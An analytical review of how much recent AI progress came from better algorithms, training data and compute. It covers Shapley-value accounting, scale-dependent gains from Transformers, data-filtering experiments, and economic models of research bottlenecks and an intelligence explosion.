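A factor's share of effective compute can differ from its share of the improvement in performance. To estimate shares of the improvement, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. In the earlier example of an old and a new algorithm, switching to the new one added 2 points if the switch came before the change in compute and 15 if it came after, so its Shapley value is 8.5. By this method, software contributed 5–40% of the improvement in predicting text, and larger models and datasets contributed the rest. Software contributed about 19% of the improvement between a network from 2012 and GPT-3.

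Logarithms avoid the problem of order only if a software improvement saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, as the simple formula assumes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which the saving grows with scale. A company trains its best model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and with $3\times10^{25}$ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so it reports a software gain of 3.3 times. With only $10^{25}$ FLOP, the 2026 methods would produce a model that the 2025 methods could match with $2.5\times10^{25}$, a gain of 2.5 times. The difference between the two gains comes from software and compute together, but the usual calculation attributes all of it to software.

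### Whitfill's objection

Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula includes a model's date but not its developer, so it treats all developers as having equally good software at any given time. Whitfill objected that some developers have better software than others, and that ignoring this could make the estimate much too high or much too low.

The labs with the most compute may well have the best software too, because they can hire more researchers and run more experiments. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a capability score, and that software becomes 3 times as efficient each year. A large lab uses ten times as much compute as a small one. Over the next year, both labs quadruple their compute, and both scores rise by 10.8 points. A statistician who assumes that the labs have equally good software estimates the effect of compute from the gap between their scores, uses that estimate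 to calculate how much of the yearly rise came from compute, and attributes the rest to software.

| Large lab's software compared with the small lab's | Gap between the labs (points) | Estimated software progress (times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times as efficient | 15 | 1.3 |
| Equally efficient | 10 | 3 |
| 3.2 times less efficient | 5 | 36 |

In the first row, the statistician thinks ten times the compute is worth 15 points. Fourfold growth in compute then seems to explain 9 of the 10.8 points, leaving only 1.8 for software. This estimate of software progress is too low if the labs with more compute also have better software, and too high if developers with poor software make up for it with extra compute, as the comment on Scher's figures suggests some did.

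According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated. If "nine times slower" refers to the logarithm of growth, the yearly growth factor falls from 3 to about 1.13, and software's share falls from 44% to 8%. The review's author, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, calls the objection potentially devastating. More models of the same kind can't fix the problem. Researchers would need to know how efficient each lab's software was, or how well older methods would perform with far more compute.

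### What the companies can see

AI companies have much of this information but usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic published some of it in December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

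If outsiders have overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, they have underestimated software progress. Suppose a new model matches the performance of an old one trained with $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP. If outsiders think the new model took $10^{26}$ FLOP, they calculate a threefold gain, but if it really took $3\times10^{25}$, the gain is tenfold. If they overestimated compute by the same factor every year, the errors would cancel out.

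Kaplan's statement would also be true if compute had grown more slowly and software had improved no faster than before. If software improved by a factor of 10 a year and compute grew by a factor of only 1.5, software's share would be 85%. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute.

Anthropic may not be typical, either. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who made similar points on the same day, said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Whitfill had this kind of difference between labs in mind.

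OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This is strong evidence that something sped up, but outsiders would need to know how much compute each model took to split the acceleration between compute and software.

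Loss also reflects only the first stage of training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models with the same loss after that stage. Their capability still rose over time, about half as fast as the capability of the best downloadable models (interval 35% to 75%). A large part of recent progress in these models therefore came from later training or other changes that estimates based on predicting text don't capture.

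### Software as the unexplained part

Researchers estimate software progress by measuring how much models improved and subtracting what they think compute contributed. Economists estimate productivity growth in a similar way, as the remainder after subtracting the contribution of extra labour and capital from the growth in output. In AI, this remainder includes gains from theory, controlled experiments, benchmark contests, data work and lucky guesses, as well as any mistakes in the compute figures.

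Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain in image recognition to batch normalization, residual connections, networks with fewer connections, automated searches for good designs and a better choice of network size. These improvements arose in different ways. Engineers adopted batch normalization for a reason that later failed a test, while the automated searches replaced human judgement with a very large number of trials. Hernandez and Brown ran only a few ablations and otherwise relied partly on the inventors' own explanations, though they warned that inventors have an incentive to stress what is new.

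Extra money could have produced some of the gain without a change in research methods. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown think this increase was probably important for maintaining the pace of progress.

Software has also improved quickly outside AI. For a class of planning and scheduling problems, it doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, on a 1,892-problem benchmark whose designer ran a company that sold such software. That rate is slightly faster than the 16-month doubling in image recognition, so rapid software progress doesn't require anything specific to deep learning. It may still require a shared way of measuring results, which both fields had.

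To test Russell and Norvig's claim, researchers would have to compare software progress across fields, companies or periods whose research methods differed in quality. The estimates in this section use only models' scores, dates, sizes and compute, so a rate of 10 times a year is no better evidence than a rate of 3 that controlled experiments explain the progress.

Research methods may have contributed more than software's share of progress, which is 44% if software improves threefold a year, because some research makes it possible to use more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that this was the main value of many changes to model design, which kept very large training runs from failing or becoming impossibly slow. The estimates count these larger runs as growth in compute, so software's share leaves out the research that made them possible.

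## Re-running history: experiments that isolate what made models more efficient

Few developers have trained an old design with a modern budget, but researchers can rebuild old methods and train them next to new ones with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues did this for network designs, and Patel and Han did it for designs and datasets together. Both groups found that years of refinements to the Transformer made training only a few times as efficient. Gundlach's group traced most of the remaining progress to the Transformer itself, while Patel and Han found a larger gain from better training data than from those refinements.

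### Removing the modern parts one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of just 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one part at a time for an older or simpler one and tried several learning rates for each version. They measured how much more compute each version needed than the original to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

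| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding word positions (rotary) | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of an older activation function | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency on its own, and together they helped less than their separate gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues put four old parts back at once (the activation function, the rescaling, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule) to get something close to the Transformer of 2017. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as this "Retro" Transformer, compared with the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

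They found the same shortfall over a longer period. Before 2017, the leading design for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Nearly all the shortfall comes from the same four parts.

Multiplying the gains measured in separate ablations can overstate the combined gain when parts depend on each other. Suppose a model needs 100 units of compute with two modern parts and 200 if either is missing, because neither works without the other. Removing each part separately shows a twofold gain, which suggests a fourfold gain from both. But a model with neither part also needs 200 units, so the true combined gain is twofold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in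 a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs, and individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9. Either way, adding up the gains in published papers will exaggerate progress, even if every paper made a fair comparison.

### LSTMs and Transformers at growing scale

A gain of 7.9 is a long way from the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. To see whether the gap might come from scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at many sizes on the same web text, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted

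$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove.

| Design | $A$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

If two designs have the same exponent $\alpha$, one of them saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If the exponents differ, the saving depends on scale. Let $C_T$ be the compute of a Transformer and $C_L$ the compute of an LSTM with the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

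$$\frac{C_L}{C_T} \propto C_T^{\,\alpha_T/\alpha_L - 1} = C_T^{\,0.39}.$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. On the fitted curves, the advantage grows from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The 29-fold figure is already an extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about $8\times10^{17}$ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, more than any of the LSTM runs used. At 2017 compute levels, the advantage would be about 77-fold.

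Gundlach and colleagues treat the four refinements since 2017 as scale-invariant because the Modern and Retro exponents are so close. This may be slightly hasty. If the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the value of those refinements would nearly double between $10^{16}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, though they would still be worth far less than the move from LSTMs.

### Rebuilding the progress up to 2023

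The study then extended the curves to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, the budget of a typical notable model in 2023, and combined the gains.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

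On a log scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. "Everything else" consists of the small refinements, with their combined gain reduced because they overlap, and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the twofold figure from earlier papers and did not test it.

The Chinchilla figure is a calculation, too. It is the compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule, assuming that the Chinchilla formula is correct. By that formula, correcting the rule saves almost no compute at $10^{19}$ FLOP, but reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at $1.3\times10^{22}$ and about sevenfold at $10^{23}$. Nobody knows which rule the developers of many older models followed, so the true historical gain could be smaller.

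The total gain of 3,360-fold works out to about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. It is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and the gap might come from better data, many small changes that the study left out, or an error in the exponents. A group with a small budget would have seen much less progress. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that better chips would give under Moore's law.

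### Progress of 63% a year, or none

Scale-dependent improvements also make the measured rate of software progress depend on which older model is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute, which grows about fourfold a year. If its software stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, measured progress against that baseline is zero. But its advantage over an LSTM keeps growing, because the LSTM falls further behind with each increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues put that growth at 63% a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold advantage in the first year becomes 1,630-fold in the second and about 2,660-fold in the third.

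A statistical model fitted only to dates, sizes and scores could show this as steady software progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post, describes it as "milking ever more advantage from the one-time LSTM-to-Transformer switch".

The right reference depends on the question. Comparing with an LSTM shows how much worse off the field would be if research had stopped in 2016. Last year's best method is a better reference for judging whether researchers are still having useful ideas, and a high rate against the LSTM gives very little evidence of that.

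The zero in this example depends on the mixture-of-experts gain staying at 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, cites two papers, one estimating a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain grows with compute. If they are right, a third important change was scale-dependent, and even the comparison with an ordinary Transformer would show some yearly "progress" without new ideas.

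Forethought also estimates how much of the measured speed depends on growing compute, using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures. With compute rising as it did between 2017 and 2025, software efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would still come from the move to Transformers.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

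The LSTM runs stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the 2023 figure relies on extrapolating a curve by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. With the curves fixed to the measured losses at $10^{16}$ FLOP, a 25% smaller gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents gives a total gain of 485-fold, and a 25% larger gap gives 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure.

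The total of 3,360 and its rough agreement with older estimates therefore deserve little weight. The 88% share is more robust, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer and Chinchilla changes accounted for most of the progress in all of these sensitivity tests.

A badly tuned LSTM would be more damaging, since the same mistake produced many false gains in published papers. Gundlach's group did try a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the one-layer version, and dropped a standard technique against memorising because it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings may exist.

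There is also evidence that a network with a running memory can scale well. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a modernised relative of the LSTM, in 672 training runs with up to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM had a lower loss for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude. Several of the researchers work for NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, but their experiments are far larger than Gundlach's.

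The two results don't conflict, because Gundlach's group deliberately used the kind of LSTM that was available in 2012. Together they suggest that attention may not have been the only way to overcome the old LSTM's limits. But the xLSTM came years later and borrows from the Transformer's layout, so it doesn't show that researchers would have found another way in 2017.

### Every model recipe with every dataset

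Gundlach's group ran no experiments on data. They measured loss, and a model's loss on one collection of text isn't a fair measure of what it gained from training on another. Patel and Han avoided this problem by using each model's average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one published recipe for building and training a model. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, to Ultra-FineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from a much larger web crawl. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at $3.16\times10^{18}$ FLOP, and ran further experiments with five amounts of compute between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP.

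They tried different model sizes at each compute budget so that a poor balance between parameters and text wouldn't lower any combination's score. They tuned learning rates at a few sizes and estimated the rest. For the curves of score against compute, they trained each model from at least three random starting points (seeds), but they used only one seed per combination in the 49-way grid.

At $10^{19}$ FLOP, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 reduced the compute needed to reach the same score 12.0-fold, and improvements in models reduced it 3.7-fold. A model trained on the 2025 dataset needed only about $8\times10^{17}$ FLOP to match the score that took $10^{19}$ FLOP with the 2019 dataset. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the combined effect.

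To check whether the two kinds of improvement depended on each other, Patel and Han fitted the grid of scores with the simplest possible formula:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{effect of recipe} + \text{effect of dataset}.$$

This explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% includes random noise and any special benefit from pairing a particular recipe with a particular dataset. They concluded that the gains were mostly independent, so a new dataset helped both old and new models.

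Their own figures complicate this a little. If the two gains were fully independent in terms of compute, together they would give a $12.0 \times 3.7 \approx 44$-fold gain. But the measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. As in Gundlach's experiments, the combined gain was much smaller than the product of the separate gains. Adding separate effects on a benchmark score can predict their joint effect reasonably well, even when multiplying compute savings overstates the joint saving.

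### What the 12-fold figure covers

The choice of test matters a lot here. The Pile, a newer dataset that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with everyday multiple-choice questions. A test of programming would probably have ranked the datasets differently.

Dataset size hardly mattered at this scale. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has 9 billion. The 12-fold gain must therefore come mainly from choosing better text. A larger run would have to repeat OpenWebText, and the newer datasets would then also have the advantage of being larger.

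Patel and Han warn that the true uncertainty about the model recipes is larger than their error bars, because they could not tune every setting. They also chose only one recipe and one dataset for each year. Their experiments could not detect some model improvements, such as those that help with very long texts, make a finished model cheaper to run or keep very large training runs stable. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or text that companies pay experts to write.

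### Millidge's argument

Patel and Han's result supports a guess that the AI researcher Beren Millidge made a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He argued that forecasters were wrong to label everything apart from compute as algorithmic. His main example compared two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training setup but performs far better, and he attributed almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained on mostly random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions much like those in the benchmarks.

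Millidge called his evidence "just vibes". For a proper test, he proposed training 2022 and 2025 model designs on data from each year, with the same compute. He expected the change in data to matter more than the change in design. Patel and Han ran a broader version of that experiment and found that it did.

They tested only part of his argument, though. Most of their datasets are selections from the same public crawl of the web, whereas Millidge put the most weight on synthetic text and on the billions of dollars companies spend on questions, answers and worked reasoning from experts. His comparison of exam results may also overstate progress in general ability. If developers choose training data to resemble the tests, benchmark scores will rise faster than general ability, which may explain some of the 12-fold gain.

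An independent guess gives a roughly similar result. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, from $43,000 to $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests splitting this into factors of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. These numbers are meant as a plausibility check, not as measurements.

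### Better data may matter less in larger models

Small models can store little of their training text, so filtering it strictly helps. Patel and Han suspect that large models can cope with much worse text, and there is now good evidence for this. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of the web, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of various sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped.

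With little compute, training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But with enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on it than on text from any of the five filters. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words Mohri and colleagues had shuffled.

This doesn't mean developers should stop filtering today. Mohri and colleagues predict that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could become the best choice at around $10^{30}$ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of a $10^{26}$-FLOP run. Below that, the best filter gradually loosens as compute grows. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), keeping the top 3% of the text worked best in small runs, but the predicted optimum at $10^{23}$ FLOP was the top 10% for one collection and the top 30% for another.

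As compute increases, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows and the advantage of strict filtering shrinks. The 12-fold figure for data could be quite wrong for a frontier model. It might be too high, because large models need less filtering, or too low, because they need far more text than OpenWebText contains.

### Where the two studies can be compared

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
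|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | LSTM | GPT-2 |
| Measure | Loss on web text | Average score on ten benchmarks |
| Training data | One dataset | Seven datasets |
| Largest runs (FLOP) | about $10^{18}$ | $10^{19}$ |
| Gain from refining the Transformer | 1.3-fold to 2.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Largest source of progress | Move to the Transformer | Better data |

The two studies overlap only on refinements to the Transformer, where their results are fairly similar and both show a small gain. Patel and Han's figure is somewhat higher, which is unsurprising since they covered more changes, including some made after 2023, where Gundlach's study stops.

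The results in the last row don't conflict, because each experiment left out what had the largest effect in the other. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, already a Transformer, and chose the best model size for every combination, so their experiment included neither of the two changes that dominate Gundlach's total. Gundlach's group kept the data fixed, so they could not have found the effect of changing it, which dominates Patel and Han's total. One of Gundlach's co-authors wrote in a comment under Millidge's post that the group does not claim that data accounts for the gap they left, or that their study explains improvements in capability more broadly.

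Nobody can combine the two totals, either, because one measures the compute saved in reaching a given loss and the other measures the compute saved in reaching a given quiz score. A combined estimate would require a larger experiment that varied design, data and scale together, and nobody has published one. Neither study covers reinforcement learning or other later stages of training, which have brought many of the gains since 2024.

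### Which research methods found the large gains

If Gundlach's reconstruction is even roughly right, most of the small gains reported in conference papers added little to language models' efficiency before 2023. This counts against the view that benchmarks sped up AI by helping researchers accumulate many small gains, as they did in speech recognition. Benchmarks may have mattered more because they made a few large improvements obvious. The Transformer's inventors showed its value on a shared translation test, and an advantage of perhaps 77-fold over the older LSTM would be hard to miss even in a sloppy comparison.

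More compute makes such an advantage easier to see. Forethought argues that even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM in 2026, because it might be 100 times as efficient as the LSTM instead of 1,000 times. Growing compute budgets may therefore have partly reduced the need for careful experiments, at least for ideas that improve with scale. That would help explain how the field moved so fast even though most of its published comparisons were poor.

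The Chinchilla correction better shows the value of controlled experiments. The original and corrected rules gave nearly the same results at $10^{19}$ FLOP, so nobody would have noticed the mistake by chance in a small model, and finding it took more than 400 training runs.

Data is the best case of all. Nobody has a theory that identifies useful text, so people who build datasets try candidates and keep what works. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, describe how they built the dataset that Patel and Han used for 2025:

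1. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens.
2. For each batch of candidate text, they continued the training for another 10 billion tokens, with the candidate making up 30% of the mixture.
3. They compared the result with the same extra training on the usual mixture.
4. They used the text that helped most as examples for a simple classifier, which then searched the whole collection for similar text.

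Each test took about 110 hours of chip time, compared with 1,200 for training a similar model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The tests are controlled comparisons scored on benchmarks, very close to what Russell and Norvig had in mind. A large role for data therefore supports their claim, even though people usually list data as a rival to it. Patel and Han also report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could make this sort of progress by running such tests themselves.

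Theory contributed less, since nobody predicted the exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 before training the models. The Transformer, which has roots in both translation and vision, is a very good example of integration, but one example can't show that closer contact between subfields usually helps as much.

Small experiments can be misleading, especially when a method's benefit depends on scale. Wang and colleagues note that after 8 billion tokens of training, a model trained on a strictly filtered dataset beat one trained on its less filtered parent dataset on one benchmark. After 380 billion tokens, the model trained on the parent dataset was ahead on several benchmarks, including that one. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

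The opposite mistake is harder to discover. Suppose a new design is 20% less efficient than the standard one at $10^{18}$ FLOP, but its relative efficiency grows as $C^{0.2}$. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, it would be nearly 13 times as efficient. A group that tests ideas only at $10^{18}$ FLOP would reject the design, and nobody would discover the mistake because nobody would train the large version.

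## Inside AI companies: is the number of experiments what limits the pace?

Some designs only work at scale, so a company has to train large versions to avoid rejecting them, and one large test uses chips that could have run hundreds of small tests. If controlled experiments drive AI progress, then the pace should depend on how many experiments a company can run and how well it chooses them. AI agents now write much of the code for these experiments, which should speed up progress a lot if companies are short of researchers, but much less if they are short of computing power.

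### From a quick test to the main training run

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the steps an idea goes through to get into one of the company's core models.

1. Researchers design a possible improvement.
2. They write evaluations to judge how well a model with the improvement performs.
3. They build the software needed to test it at scale.
4. During training, they look for bugs and for unsafe behaviour.
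5. They add the winning ideas to a core training run.

A failure at any step can hold up all the others.

Alex Paino gave more detail about the testing in a discussion of GPT-4.5 that OpenAI published in 2025. The team started from a setup it trusted, such as GPT-4's, and added changes. Winning one comparison wasn't enough, because the team wanted each change's benefit to persist as the runs got larger, without tapering off.

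Small training runs can predict some results of larger ones very well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But those runs used the same methods as GPT-4, so they showed only how those methods scale. A team with a new method has no such earlier runs to extrapolate from, so it has to do runs of several sizes.

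An invented budget shows where the compute goes if a company tests this way.

| Stage | Runs | Compute per run (FLOP) | Share of experiment compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests of single ideas | 1,000 | $10^{21}$ | 3 |
| Larger tests of the best ideas | 100 | $10^{22}$ | 3 |
| Tests of a few changes together | 10 | $10^{23}$ | 3 |
| Rehearsals for the main run | 3 | $10^{25}$ | 91 |

If agents let this company run ten times as many quick tests, it needs only 27% more compute, but if it also runs ten times as many rehearsals, it needs more than nine times its original compute. Whether compute limits the pace therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small runs.

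### How much compute goes to experiments

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute between research and training. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, including about $5 billion on research and development, and that the final training runs of released models accounted for only a minority of that $5 billion.

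The two figures probably separate training from experiments differently. A large run that tests a method, or that produces a model the company never releases, could count as training in the first and as an experiment in the second. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI spends more on finding out what to train than on training it, as Russell and Norvig's claim would lead us to expect in a field that depends on experiments.

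In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and in the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. So they had plenty of other experiments ready to run, which is some evidence that chips are scarce. But the extra experiments may not have been worth much, since people will find some use for a chip that would otherwise stand idle.

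### Researchers and compute in one formula

Economists treat research as a kind of production with two inputs, labour $L$ and experiment compute $K$:

$$R = \left(aL^r + (1-a)K^r\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $R$ is research output, $a$ is the weight on labour, and $r$ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The usual measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-r)$. When $\sigma$ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so a company can keep making progress by adding only one of them. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much progress the company can make. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $L^a K^{1-a}$.

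Suppose the two inputs have equal weight ($a = 0.5$) and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

The three cases lead to fairly similar forecasts with ten times the labour, but to very different ones with a hundred times, which AI agents might well provide.

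Whitfill and Wu give the intuition for each side. One side argues that researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, choose them better and run them at a smaller scale, so they need less compute. Sceptics reply that somebody eventually has to test the idea, and that the tests that matter need a lot of compute.

Human labour can also be the scarce input, if AI can do only some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling for this case. If AI does a share $s$ of the tasks and people do the rest, then even with unlimited compute, research capacity can't exceed

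$$\frac{L}{(1-s)^{1/(1-\sigma)}},$$

where $L$ is human labour and $\sigma$, here below 1, is the elasticity between tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating half the tasks raises the ceiling to 4 times what people could do alone, and automating 90% raises it to 100 times. The last few tasks matter enormously.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) further divides the possible shortages into human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running the AI researchers, and compute for training. A company that removed one of these shortages could then be limited by another.

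### When would AI research feed on itself?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on at increasing speed. Whitfill and Wu ask whether this could happen with a fixed stock of chips. They write the rate at which algorithms improve as

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} R^{\lambda},$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once.

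Now suppose AI can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms then let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so $L$ grows with $A$.

- If labour and compute are substitutes, $R$ eventually grows in proportion to $A$, and the right-hand side behaves like $A^{\phi+\lambda}$. Growth is explosive if $\phi + \lambda$ is greater than 1, which earlier research considers possible.
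- If they are complements, $R$ hits its ceiling and only $A^{\phi}$ is left. Growth is explosive only if $\phi$ is greater than 1. But then human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on which side of 1 the elasticity falls.

### One history, two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute can substitute for researchers, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute, and the size of the shift gives the elasticity of substitution.

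Counting raw compute gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes an explosion plausible. Counting near-frontier experiments instead, which adjusts for the size of the company's largest models, gives −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same history can produce both answers. At a hypothetical company, research compute grows 1,000-fold and staff grows tenfold, while compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. Compute per researcher has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative price, so the elasticity is $\ln 100/\ln 10 = 2$.

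But the company's largest model now also takes 1,000 times as much compute. If we keep the company the same but count only frontier-sized experiments, it can run no more of them than before, and ten times as many researchers share them. Each experiment costs 100 times as much relative to a researcher's wage. The number of experiments per researcher has fallen tenfold in response to a 100-fold rise in relative price, so the elasticity is $\ln 10/\ln 100 = 0.5$.

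Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their headcounts included sales and office staff as well as researchers. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied the 1:3 ratio from 2024 to every company in every year. Their figures for the number of frontier experiments depend on this assumption, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong.

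The first estimate also depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the key threshold of 1. The difference is too small to tell whether the true value is also below 1.

The truth probably lies between the two definitions, since companies run many small tests and a few large ones. Whitfill and Wu include a number $x$ for how much researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run a thousandth of the frontier's size is as informative as a full-size one, the company can do 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant $x$ doesn't change their conclusion. But if AI researchers became steadily better at extrapolating, the effect would be like a growing supply of compute, and the pessimistic result would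 no longer follow.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

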